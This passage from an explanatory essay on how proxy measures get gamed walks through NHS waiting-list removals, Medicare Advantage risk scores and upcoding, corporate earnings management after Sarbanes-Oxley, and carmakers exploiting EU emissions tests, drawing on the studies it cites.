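The health department denied manipulating the list and replied that more than 85% of removals followed direct care. That figure is accurate but does not settle the matter, because the size of the list also depends on how many people join it. Suppose 100 people join while hospitals treat 86 and remove 15 others. The list shrinks by one, and about 85% of those who left it received care, but without the other 15 removals it would have grown by 14. It would still be unfair to blame validation for the whole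 difference, since some of the 100 new entries may have been mistakes.

A better comparison is with the number of unreported removals in earlier years. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* counted 4.6 million unreported removals in the 18 months after Labour took office in July 2024, up from 4.3 million in the previous 18. The list fell by 330,000, but would have fallen by only 110,000 if removals had stayed at the earlier level, so by this measure the extra removals account for two thirds of the fall. Sky's headline figure was 17% because it compared the extra removals with the whole change from a growing list to a shrinking one. A report by the Health Foundation and the Nuffield Trust, covered in HSJ, a magazine for health managers, also concluded that more treatment did not explain most of the fall.

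Not all the monthly figures suggest gaming. The list fell by 87,000 in November 2025, and some commentators attributed this to validation, but Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall* found that unreported removals were not particularly high that month or the next. In Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* (2026), Sarah Scobie described a "last minute scramble" before the March deadline. Luke Evans, a Conservative health spokesman, later wrote in ConservativeHome that removals had risen by almost 100,000 in a single month, and asked whether hospitals had been under pressure to meet the target. He was attacking a rival party's record, and a routine clean-up at the end of the financial year could also cause such a rise.

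The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* told NHS England to investigate why unreported removals happen and to set out how it would reduce them. In April 2026 the government released monthly totals but not the reasons for the removals. *Waiting Lists and Unreported Removals* (2026), part of a complaint to the regulator, asks whether hospitals told the patients concerned and how many later had to rejoin a list. Following up a random sample of removed patients would answer much of this by showing how many still needed treatment.

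## Medicare payments adjusted for how sick patients are

American health insurers have much more influence over who joins their plans than English hospitals have over who joins their waiting lists. Since the 1980s, the US government has struggled to stop insurers from profiting by attracting healthy people.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays a private plan a fixed sum for each member, and the plan keeps whatever it does not spend. This gives the plan a reason to avoid wasteful treatment, but also to attract people who need little treatment.

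The goal was to pay a plan no more than the same person would have cost in traditional Medicare. The proxy is a *risk score*, where 1 means average expected cost. Medicare multiplies the score by the county's base rate. If the base rate is $10,000, a plan receives $8,000 for a member who scores 0.8 and $20,000 for one who scores 2.

In the 1980s and 1990s the score reflected little more than age, sex, disability and poverty. *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) reports that these explained only about 1% of the differences in people's costs. A plan could receive the same payment for two 75-year-old women in the same county even if one had heart failure and the other was healthy. Plans had to accept everyone who applied, but they could try to attract healthier people through advertising and extras such as free gym memberships. Earlier studies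 found that people who switched to private plans cost 20 to 37% less than similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare.

### Tying payment to diagnoses

In 2004 Medicare began to phase in a score that also counted about 70 categories of disease. The diagnoses that doctors and hospitals recorded in one year determined the payment for the next. The new score explained 11% of the differences in costs. It also reduced the penalty for enrolling people with the listed diseases, much as adjusting for client mix had done for job-training centres. But insurers could probably predict at least 20 to 25% of the differences, so they could still make money from what the score left out.

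Brown and colleagues used a survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006 to compare people who left traditional Medicare for a private plan with people who stayed. They looked at both groups' diagnoses and costs from the year before. Before 2004, the joiners' scores under the new formula would have been about 0.3 lower than the stayers'. After 2004, about a third of that gap closed, so plans were enrolling people with more recorded illness. But the joiners had cost $2,847 less than the stayers before the reform, and that difference barely changed. As a result, joiners' costs fell by more than $1,200 relative to what their scores predicted.

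The formula accurately predicted the average costs of people who joined before it existed. In a 2011 draft of the paper, Brown and colleagues estimated that it would have cut the overpayment for this group by more than $800 per person. It did much worse once plans had a reason to look for people whose costs it overestimated, as Goodhart's law would predict.

### Why sicker members can be more profitable

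Sick people's costs vary more than healthy people's, so plans have more opportunity to find sick patients who cost less than Medicare pays for them. Brown and colleagues illustrated this with three invented kinds of patient, each a third of the population. The figures can be read as thousands of dollars a year.

| Patient | Cost | Old payment | Old overpayment | New payment | New overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
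| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Cancer, having chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | −5 | 9.5 | −3.5 |

Under the old system, the plan receives the average cost of 8 for everyone, so it gains most by attracting healthy people, who cost 5. The new system pays 5 for a healthy person and 9.5 for anyone with cancer, the average of 6 for patients in remission and 13 for other cancer patients. The plan now gains most by attracting patients in remission, and the overpayment per person rises from 3 to 3.5, even though the payment for cancer equals its average cost.

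If the two cancer patients cost 7 and 12 instead, the average is still 9.5, but the overpayment for the cheaper one is only 2.5, so the reform saves money. Whether a better score reduces overpayment therefore depends on how widely costs vary among people with the same score.

In the real data they varied a great deal. A plan could never gain more than $3,500 from someone with a score of 0.5, because care can't cost less than zero. If it could avoid the most expensive tenth of people with a score of 5, it would gain more than $9,000 on each of the others. Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare agency from 2001 to 2003, later said that "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000".

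One of the new disease categories set a single price for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer. Breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer, so women in this category were more profitable than men. After 2004 the women became more likely to join private plans, but the men did not. Brown and colleagues could not establish how plans attracted the cheaper patients, but thought targeted advertising was one likely method.

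This kind of recruiting is expensive. In the example, a plan spends 1 to attract a healthy person and 2 to attract a patient in remission. Its profit falls from 2 to 1.5 while the government's overpayment rises, and the plan spends the difference on recruiting.

Private plans did not report what their members' care cost, so Brown and colleagues used deaths as an independent check. In traditional Medicare, whether someone died that year explained more of the variation in costs than the risk score did. Members of private plans were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare, both before and after 2004, but the new scores accounted for less of this difference than the old ones had. The researchers calculated that overpayment had risen by $317 per member a year, or by between $736 and $988 when they included general payment increases to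 plans from around the same time.

The $317 estimate depends on deaths and costs being related in the same way in private plans as in traditional Medicare. Better care in private plans could also have reduced deaths, though the study found little sign that care had improved. Its main, more cautious conclusion was that there was no evidence of a net fall in overpayments.

### Evidence that selection fell

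In *How Much Favorable Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* (2015), Joseph Newhouse and colleagues found instead that the new score and other rules had markedly reduced the overpayment from enrolling people who were cheaper to cover. One of those rules, from 2006, stopped members from leaving a plan in any month, so they could no longer return to traditional Medicare as soon as they fell ill. Newhouse and colleagues thought that at least some of the remaining selection reflected lasting differences between private plans and traditional Medicare rather than new recruiting tactics.

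The two studies may disagree partly because they cover different years. Brown and colleagues' data end in 2006, when the new formula still determined only 75% of the score. The government also raised payments to all plans, from about 108% of traditional Medicare's costs in 2004–06 to 113 or 114% in 2007–09, before allowing for any selection. In the three-patient example, if payments rose 20%, a plan would make 4.8 by accepting all three patients and 3.4 by recruiting only the one in remission. If selection fell because of the higher payments, the government had replaced one kind of overpayment with another.

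The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, found in 2012 that selection within scores had been about as strong in 2007 and 2008 as Brown and colleagues had estimated. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that members of private plans in 2023 would have cost 9% less in traditional Medicare than their scores predicted, a figure that has hardly changed since 2015. Plans may not have caused all of this gap. People who seldom go to the doctor, for example, may be more willing to join a plan that limits their choice of doctors.

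### Recording more diagnoses

A plan can also get paid more without changing who joins. MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man with diabetes. A plan would have received $8,010 for him in 2022, or $11,630 if it had also recorded that he had vascular disease.

Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for procedures, so they gain little by listing every condition a patient has. Private plans have more reason to be thorough, and some pay doctors for each diagnosis they confirm. Plans also use *health risk assessments*, which are check-ups or home visits that include questions about a member's conditions, and *chart reviews*, in which staff search medical records for diagnoses that doctors did not report. Plans received about $34 billion in 2023 for diagnoses that came only from these two sources.

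Many of these diagnoses are accurate but can still lead to overpayment, because the formula bases its prices on traditional Medicare. If doctors there record kidney disease only when it causes problems, the price reflects the cost of those cases. A plan that records every mild case then collects that price for members who need little extra care.

It is hard to tell how much of the difference in scores comes from coding, because members of private plans might really be sicker or healthier than people in traditional Medicare. In *Upcoding* (2020), Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton addressed this by looking at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. Moving people between private plans and traditional Medicare doesn't change this average, so they could use it to detect the effect of coding. Suppose a county has 50 healthy people who score 0.5 and 50 sick people who score 1.5, so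 the average is 1. If 20 healthy people join a private plan, the average in traditional Medicare rises to 1.125, but the county average is still 1. If the plan then raises its members' scores by 10% through more thorough coding, the county average rises to 1.01.

Geruso and Layton found that average scores rose in counties where private enrolment grew. They estimated that private members' scores were 6 to 16% higher than those the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, with larger gaps where insurers and doctors had closer business ties. A new member's first score comes from diagnoses made before joining, so any effect of private plans on scores should appear only after a delay, as it did in the county averages. The estimate could be wrong if people's health happened to worsen in the same counties and years in which private plans grew, but the worsening would also have to follow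 the same delay.

Newer studies that MedPAC reviewed have checked the diagnoses against other evidence. One used laboratory results and medical records to compare people of similar age and sex. It found that diabetes was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Another study, however, found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. A third followed doctors who joined corporate primary-care groups. The risk scores of their patients in private plans rose by 25% within two years, but those patients used no more care, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise.

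Medicare first responded by reducing every private plan's scores by the same percentage. The cut began at 3.41% in 2010 and has been 5.9% since 2018. This reduces spending, but a plan still earns more for every diagnosis it adds, and plans that add few diagnoses are paid less because other plans add many. In 2024, coding at the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8% below the level in traditional Medicare to about 20% above it.

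### The revised formula of 2024

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, then changed which diagnoses raise payments to private plans. It phased in a new version of the formula, V28, over three years from 2024. V28 drops or limits the value of diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. Angina, a kind of chest pain, no longer counts. Diabetes now has the same value with or without complications, because plans had been recording the complicated forms far more often.

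V28 seems to have worked largely as intended. MedPAC estimates that coding would have made private insurers' scores 18% too high in 2024 under the old formula, but only 9% too high under V28. Because Medicare was still blending the two formulas, the actual excess fell from 17% in 2023 to 14% in 2024, and MedPAC projects 10% for 2026. V28 also affected the heaviest coders most, which a uniform cut could not do. It lowered scores by 23 percentage points at insurers whose coding had been more than 25% above traditional Medicare's, and by less than two points at those slightly below it. But it had very different effects on some insurers whose coding had been nearly identical under the old formula.

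Members' extra benefits did not shrink on average. Plans bid the amount they need to provide standard Medicare benefits. Medicare then gives them part of the difference between the bid and a maximum payment, mostly to spend on extras such as dental care. Plans lowered their bids as V28 reduced scores, and these payments still reached a record $222 per member a month in 2026.

It is too early to say how much coding will shift to the diagnoses that still raise payments. MedPAC has data on only one year of V28, and its projections do not explicitly allow for plans adapting to the new formula. Coding grew faster than usual in 2015, while Medicare was phasing in an earlier formula that had also removed some overused diagnoses, which is a discouraging precedent. Plans for people with chronic conditions are also worth watching, because they may find it easier to identify diagnoses that raise payments.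 Their enrolment rose by 54% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, though the growth began before V28.

### How much Medicare still overpays

MedPAC expects Medicare to pay private plans $615 billion in 2026, which is $76 billion, or 14%, more than the same members would cost in traditional Medicare. Before accounting for selection and coding, payments appear to be about 99% of traditional Medicare's costs, a shortfall of $3 billion. Selection adds about 11 percentage points ($57 billion) and coding about 4 ($22 billion). The gap was 21% in 2023 and has narrowed mostly because coding now adds less.

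CMS corrects for less coding than MedPAC finds. The 5.9% cut is the legal minimum, and CMS has never used its power to go further. MedPAC's unrounded projection is that coding makes private scores 10.3% too high in 2026. After the cut they are still

$$1.103 \times (1 - 0.059) - 1 = 3.8\%$$

too high, and removing the whole gap would take a cut of about 9.3%. CMS does expect scores to keep rising. In a January 2026 fact sheet, CMS (2026) forecast that the underlying trend in coding would raise private scores by 2.45% in 2027.

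MedPAC compares people of the same age and sex who also match on whether they qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and whether they live in an institution. It attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding, so its estimate would be too high if private members were sicker in other ways. MedPAC also lowered its estimate of the 2025 coding gap from 16%, published that year, to 12% a year later. Still, the laboratory results give little reason to think that private members are generally sicker, and several recent studies using other methods produced slightly larger estimates of coding than MedPAC's. CMS's 5.9% is weak evidence that MedPAC is wrong, because it is a minimum set by law and not a measurement.

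MedPAC also checked its total against plans' own bids. If there were no selection or excess coding, the bids would imply that plans spend 28% less on medical care than traditional Medicare would on the same people. MedPAC's adjustments reduce that saving to 18%, much closer to the 12 to 16% that recent studies have found. So plans probably provide standard benefits more cheaply, but taxpayers do not get the saving. Much of the 14% pays for members' extra benefits, so it is not all profit. But people in traditional Medicare, who do not receive those benefits, help pay for them through premiums that are about $175 a year higher.

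### Audits and the proposals of 2026

CMS audits plans by checking whether medical records support the diagnoses the plans submitted. Federal inspectors who examined diagnoses they considered high-risk found no support for 70% of them. Of the stroke diagnoses that appeared on only one doctor's record, with no matching hospital record, 96% were errors. Most of these patients should have been recorded as having a "history of stroke", which earns the plan no extra payment. Because the inspectors picked suspicious diagnoses, the error rate for all diagnoses must be lower. *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*, from the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL, cites federal estimates that unsupported diagnoses cost about $17 billion a year.

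Audits have recovered little of this money. For 2007 payments, CMS got back just $13.7 million from 37 contracts, because it reclaimed money only for the members whose records it had checked. Under this method, if an audit of 200 members finds an average overpayment of $500, the plan repays $100,000. If CMS could apply the same average to 50,000 members, the plan would repay $25 million.

CMS adopted a rule in 2023 that let it extend audit results in this way. The insurer Humana sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in September 2025 because CMS had not followed the proper procedure. The government appealed, arguing in its *Defendants Opening Brief* (2026) that the proposed rule had given insurers enough notice of the final one.

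CMS has expanded its audits from 58 contracts for 2018 payments to 355 for 2019 payments. The accounting firm EY (2026) reported that CMS planned to use AI to help its staff review records. Some plans and their contractors already use AI to find the records most likely to yield more revenue.

In January 2026 CMS also proposed to stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that plans had not linked to a particular visit, starting with 2027 payments. This would reduce the reward plans get for searching old records, even when the diagnoses they find are true. MedPAC would go further and exclude diagnoses that appear only in chart reviews or health risk assessments, which together account for about half of the coding gap.

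On 16 November CMS proposed new audit rules as part of a wider plan (Vaidya 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*). It estimates that the audit changes could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments (EconoTimes 2026, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*), and it is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Four days later it proposed changes to the bonuses that plans earn for high quality ratings, which would reduce payments by more than $100 billion over a decade (Pifer Parduhn 2026, *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*).

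Even a perfect audit would not reduce the $57 billion that MedPAC attributes to selection, because a member whose medical record is accurate can still cost less than the score predicts.

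## Company earnings and short-term management

Humana, the insurer that sued over Medicare's audits, reports its profits every three months, like other publicly traded American companies. Analysts forecast these profits, usually as *earnings per share*, which is profit divided by the number of shares. When a company falls short of the forecast, its share price often drops, and this hurts executives who hold its shares or earn bonuses for meeting profit targets. Quarterly earnings are a proxy for what shareholders want, which is a company that makes money for many years.

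A company may need only a small amount of extra profit to meet analysts' forecasts. Suppose it has 100 million shares, analysts expect earnings of 50 cents a share, and it is heading for 49. Ignoring tax, it needs another $1 million of profit, which its managers can report in two ways. They can use *accounting earnings management*, which changes how the accounts record the business. For example, they might assume that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills, which reduces the loss recorded this quarter. They can also change the business itself, which is called *real earnings management*. For example, they might cut $1 million of research, because American accounting rules treat most research spending as an immediate cost, even if the research pays off years later.

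Many accounting estimates are honest guesses, but choosing an estimate to hit a target is manipulation. Real earnings management, in which managers change business decisions to hit the target, can leave every figure in the accounts true, so an auditor has nothing to correct.

### What executives would give up to meet a target

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. In the survey, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. To meet an earnings target, 80% would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value.

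In the Fuqua School of Business's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, one of the researchers said they were surprised that executives admitted to real actions rather than accounting adjustments. This may be partly because the survey took place in late 2003, soon after several huge accounting scandals, when executives had good reason both to avoid accounting tricks and not to admit to them. The answers don't show how much value companies lost, but it is striking that so many executives said they would sacrifice shareholder value.

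### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. In June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of running costs as investment, which let it spread those costs over later years. Congress responded in July with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The law required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts personally, and they might have to repay bonuses if misconduct made the accounts wrong. It also created a board to inspect auditors, required companies to assess their internal controls, and lengthened prison sentences for fraud.

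These changes made reported earnings harder to falsify but did not change what investors and analysts rewarded. A company one cent short of its forecast therefore had as much reason as before to raise its reported earnings by a cent.

*Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) compared the two kinds of earnings management before and after the law, using data on more than 8,000 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005.

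They measured accounting choices through *accruals*, the difference between a company's earnings and the cash its operations brought in. Some accruals are normal. A growing company has more unpaid bills from customers, and depreciation lowers profit without using any cash. To estimate the normal level, they fitted this equation to each industry in each year:

$$\frac{\text{accruals}}{A} = k_1\frac{1}{A} + k_2\frac{\Delta R}{A} + k_3\frac{P}{A} + \text{error}.$$

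Here $A$ is the company's assets at the start of the year, $\Delta R$ is the change in its revenue, and $P$ is the original cost of its property and equipment. When they used the equation to predict a company's normal accruals, they first subtracted any rise in customers' unpaid bills from $\Delta R$, because a company can inflate its revenue with doubtful sales on credit.

Take an invented company with assets of $1,000 million and equipment that cost $500 million. Its revenue rises by $100 million, of which customers have yet to pay $40 million. If $k_1$ is zero, $k_2$ is 0.1 and $k_3$ is −0.08, its normal accruals are

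$$0.1 \times 60 - 0.08 \times 500 = -34,$$

or minus $34 million. If it reports earnings of $50 million and cash flow of $60 million, its actual accruals are minus $10 million. That is $24 million above normal, nearly half of its profit.

For real earnings management, Cohen and colleagues estimated normal levels of three other quantities and looked for departures from them:

- Unusually low cash flow for a given level of sales may mean that a company has used discounts or easy credit to bring sales forward.
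- Unusually low spending on research, advertising and administration may mean that managers have cut it to raise profit.
- Unusually high production costs may mean that a factory is making more than it can sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million, spends $10 on materials per unit and sells 10,000 units. If it makes exactly 10,000, each costs $110. If it makes 12,500, each costs $90, and the recorded cost of the 10,000 it sold falls by $200,000. Profit rises by the same amount, although the company has spent an extra $25,000 on goods that are sitting in a warehouse.

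### What fell and what rose after 2002

Earnings management through accounting grew from 1987, peaked in 2000 and 2001, and fell after the law. The fall was about three times as large for accruals that raised profits as for those that lowered them. Companies that narrowly avoided a loss, narrowly beat the previous year's profit, or met the analysts' forecast with at most a cent to spare had probably managed their earnings. After the law, such companies also used fewer profit-raising accruals than similar companies had before it.

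Known cases give the measure of accounting choices some support. All but one of the companies involved in the scandals ranked in the top tenth in 2000 and 2001. But the measure also picks up events that aren't manipulation. Cohen and colleagues read the accounts of 12 companies with very high figures and found that more than half had taken large write-downs or restructuring charges.

Cohen and colleagues also concluded that real earnings management had increased, reversing an earlier decline. This finding is less secure. Production costs rose and discretionary spending fell, as expected if managers were manipulating the business, but cash flow also rose, and discounts and overproduction should reduce it. Their combined index, as they described it, adds the three figures. A cut in research therefore lowers the index, even though such a cut is supposed to be a sign of more earnings management.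 Companies that had just met a target also scored lower on this index than other companies both before and after the law, which is odd if the index measures what companies do to meet targets.

*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* finds that both kinds of earnings management fell soon after the new rules. Real earnings management, such as cutting research, stayed lower, but accounting earnings management later returned to its old level. Both studies support an early fall in accounting earnings management, though that fall may not have lasted. Their findings differ on whether companies switched to real earnings management.

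The before-and-after comparison also can't show how much of any change was due to Sarbanes-Oxley, because the law covered almost all the companies in the data at once and left no good comparison group. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that investors, auditors and regulators had become more vigilant, and that the scandals had made managers more careful. Executives' pay was changing too. Stock options, which let them profit from a higher share price, peaked at about 45% of their pay in 2001. Once the researchers took pay into account, accounting earnings management was no longer unusually high in the scandal years.

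The link with options, however, depended on when they were granted. In the published version of the paper, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found more profit-raising accruals where executives held unexercised options from earlier years, but fewer where they had just received new ones. One possible reason is that a new option usually lets the executive buy shares at the price on the day it is granted, so a high price that day makes the option less valuable.

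### When managers switch methods and when they give up

A 2012 study by the economist Amy Zang offered better evidence that companies trade one method off against the other. She compared companies by how difficult or risky each method was for them. Companies whose auditors watched them more closely, or that had already used up much of their room for favourable accounting, relied more on real earnings management. Companies in poor financial health, for which a bad business decision was more dangerous, relied more on favourable accounting. This comparison does not depend only on what changed in 2002, but closely watched companies may differ from others in ways she could not observe.

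Managers have to cut research or offer discounts before the year ends, but they can still adjust many accounting estimates afterwards. Zang also found that when the earlier actions had raised profit by more than expected, managers manipulated the accounts less, as they would if they were aiming for a particular profit figure.

Unlike the agent in the multitask model, a manager with a fixed gap to close can substitute real actions for accounting choices, and a small calculation shows how a stricter audit could then either increase real earnings management or stop it. Suppose a manager closes a gap of $G$ million dollars with $x$ million from accounting and $y$ million from real actions, at a personal cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}cy^2$. The cheapest mix makes the last dollar equally costly either way, so $ax = cy$ and

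$$x = \frac{c}{a+c}\,G, \qquad y = \frac{a}{a+c}\,G, \qquad \text{total cost} = \frac{ac}{2(a+c)}\,G^2.$$

Suppose $c$ is 3 and a stricter audit raises $a$ from 1 to 3. Meeting the target is worth 50 to the manager, who gives up if it costs more than that.

| Gap | Audit | Cost of meeting the target | Accounting ($x$) | Real actions ($y$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Lax | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | Strict | 48 | 4 | 4 |
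| 10 | Lax | 37.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | Strict | 75 | 0 | 0 |

The strict audit doubles the real actions when the gap is 8, but when the gap is 10, the manager accepts missing the target and does neither. Across the economy, real earnings management could therefore rise or fall after a law like Sarbanes-Oxley, depending on how far companies are from their targets and how much they gain by meeting them.

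### Does meeting the target harm companies later?

A company's later performance is a reasonable check on whether managers harmed it to meet a target, but the evidence is mixed. In 2009 Sanjeev Bhojraj and colleagues compared companies that narrowly beat forecasts with low-quality earnings, helped by accruals or spending cuts, with companies that narrowly missed with high-quality earnings. The first group's shares did better at first but worse over three years. Katherine Gunny found in 2010 that companies that used real earnings management to just meet a target later performed better than similar companies that did not. Some managers may cut spending because they are confident that the company will soon recover, and a small cut could then be a sensible way to avoid alarming investors.

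*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Stephen Terry, 2023) estimates the harm to the wider economy. Terry found that companies that just met analysts' forecasts increased research spending more slowly than companies that just missed, and later innovated less. Executives who just missed were paid less, which gave them a reason to cut research spending to meet the forecast. He then fitted a model of the economy to data like these. In the model, short-term pressure reduces growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers people's welfare by about 1%.

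Over 50 years, that loss of growth would leave the economy about 2.5% smaller. The estimate depends on the model, especially on how much other companies benefit from each company's research. In this model, short-term pressure can benefit a company's own shareholders, because it restrains managers who would otherwise overspend on research. Shareholders may then have little reason to remove the pressure, although the economy as a whole would gain.

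### The bank that tried a balanced scorecard

Sarbanes-Oxley made an existing measure harder to falsify. Companies can also try to measure more of what they want. In 1992 Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed the *balanced scorecard*, which adds measures of customers, internal operations and learning to the financial ones. A manager who raises this quarter's profit by neglecting customers should score worse on the customer measures.

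Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer studied a large financial services company that used a scorecard to set bonuses for its bank branch managers. Managers had learned to exploit an earlier bonus formula, so the company adopted this broader system, which left room for judgement. Supervisors graded each manager in six areas, including finance, customers, staff and internal controls, and decided how much weight to give each area.

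Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) reported that supervisors put most of the weight on financial results, changed the criteria from quarter to quarter, and considered things that were not on the scorecard. The supervisors ignored some measures that predicted a branch's future financial results well and used others that did not.

A scorecard with many measures can therefore still mainly reward performance in one area. If finance gets 70% of the weight and each of the other five areas gets 6%, a manager gains nearly 12 times as much from improving by one grade in finance as in any of the others.

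The supervisors' discretion had made the system harder to game, but it also made it hard to trust. Branch managers complained of favouritism and said they did not know what they had to do to earn a bonus. The bank eventually replaced the scorecard with a formula based only on revenue, which was easier to understand but covered much less of what the bank needed from its branches, leaving out both costs and customers.

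The study covered one bank, with no similar bank for comparison, and was mainly about how supervisors set bonuses. It cannot show whether customers would have fared better if supervisors had kept to fixed weights.

### Does reporting less often help?

Another proposed remedy is to report earnings less often. A company that reports every six months instead of every quarter has half as many dates on which to miss a forecast, but investors wait longer for reliable information and may take longer to spot trouble.

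The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required quarterly reports since 1970. Before that, companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times. This allowed Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam, in a 2018 study, to compare companies that had begun to report more often with companies that had not. Investment fell substantially at those that reported more often. They thought short-term thinking by managers explained this better than closer scrutiny putting a stop to wasteful projects. A 2012 study of the same era, which Kraft also worked on, found that more frequent reports narrowed the gap between what different investors knew and made it cheaper for companies to raise money.

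A more recent test comes from Britain, which began to require quarterly updates from companies in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found that neither change had a clear effect on companies' investment. When the requirement began, more companies published forecasts and analyst coverage increased. When it ended, barely 10% of companies stopped reporting quarterly, according to a 2017 CFA Institute paper cited by AJ Bell Investcentre. AB magazine's *US mulls end to quarterly reporting* notes that large multinationals in particular kept some form of quarterly report because investors wanted it.

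The British and American results may differ because the changes in reporting were different. The British rules required only a short description of how business was going, not full quarterly accounts, so they may have put less pressure on managers. Few companies stopped reporting quarterly in 2014, so that change provides little evidence about what happens when most companies report less often. The American study covers a larger change, but one that took place more than fifty years ago, when far fewer analysts published forecasts. Neither case closely matches the situation of a large American company today.

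Forecasts may matter more than earnings reports. The law professor James Park, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing the Frequency of Quarterly Earnings Reports* (2022), has proposed requiring companies to publish their earnings projections and the assumptions behind them. Investors might then react less to small changes from one quarter to the next. But a published projection could become another target that managers feel they have to meet.

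### The American proposal of 2026

In September 2025 President Trump called for an end to compulsory quarterly reports. On 5 May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies choose between quarterly reports and a new half-yearly report. Ho (2026), in *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, linked the plan to SEC chairman Paul Atkins's aim of encouraging more companies to go public.

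Two weeks later the SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee released a draft recommendation against the plan. By 8 August the agency had received more than 170,000 original comment letters, 99.5% of them opposed, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Tzachi Zach, the accounting professor who counted the letters, wrote in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* (2026) that no federal rule proposal had ever faced so much opposition. The letters are good evidence that the plan is unpopular with people who write to the SEC, but not good evidence of how it would affect investment.

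Researchers are divided too. Rice Business' *10-Q rarely breaks earnings news so why keep it* argues that research favours making the quarterly filing optional over abolishing it, because the filing still gives investors a standard record for comparing companies. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warned that giving companies more options could make reporting less standardised. On 24 November, when the rule was still a proposal, a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the rule's benefits and understated its harms.

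If the SEC adopts the rule, many companies may keep announcing quarterly earnings anyway, as most British companies did. Others may choose to switch to protect long-term projects or to delay bad news, so comparing them with companies that stay quarterly will not by itself show whether less frequent reporting helped.

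## Car emissions tests in Europe

Sarbanes-Oxley covered almost every listed company at once, so researchers had little to compare them with. European cars offer a better comparison, because regulators reformed the tests for two exhaust gases from the same cars in different ways. The gases were carbon dioxide (CO2), which warms the climate, and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage people's lungs. Regulators wanted to reduce emissions of both on the road, and used emissions in a laboratory as the proxy. From 2017 they introduced a more realistic laboratory test for CO2, and for NOx they added a test on public roads that new models had to pass.

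### The old laboratory test

A car's CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so one test measures both. In the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, a professional driver drove a car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. Testers also let the car coast to measure its air resistance.

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) collects press and industry accounts of how carmakers exploited the test. The rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars, so carmakers removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over body seams and overinflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to be efficient at exactly the speeds used in the test. Carmakers paid the outside laboratories that did the testing.

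At first the test results mattered mainly for advertising, labels and limits on other pollutants. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each maker's new cars, and it phased the limit in from 2012 to 2015. No maker met the limit when the EU announced it, and makers that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several governments also began to tax cars according to their official CO2 figures.

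The *gap* is the percentage by which a car's emissions on the road exceed its official figure. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), estimates the gap from the fuel and mileage that drivers log on a German website. The gap grew from about 4% for 2001 cars to 37% for 2016 cars.

### How much of the improvement was false

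Reynaert and Sallee compared official fuel consumption figures with 24 million fuel purchases by about 266,000 Dutch drivers, most of whom had company cars. The drivers paid with a fuel card and entered their mileage at the pump. The gap between official and actual fuel consumption was mostly between 12 and 20% for models released before 2007. It then rose steeply, to almost 55% for 2014 models.

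For example, if a car model's official fuel use fell from 6 litres per 100 km to 4 while its use on the road fell from 6.9 to 6.2, the gap between the two would grow from 15% to 55%. Drivers would save 0.7 litres per 100 km instead of the promised 2, so 65% of the apparent saving would be false. Reynaert and Sallee estimated that, in practice, about 65% of the apparent gains since the policy began were false.

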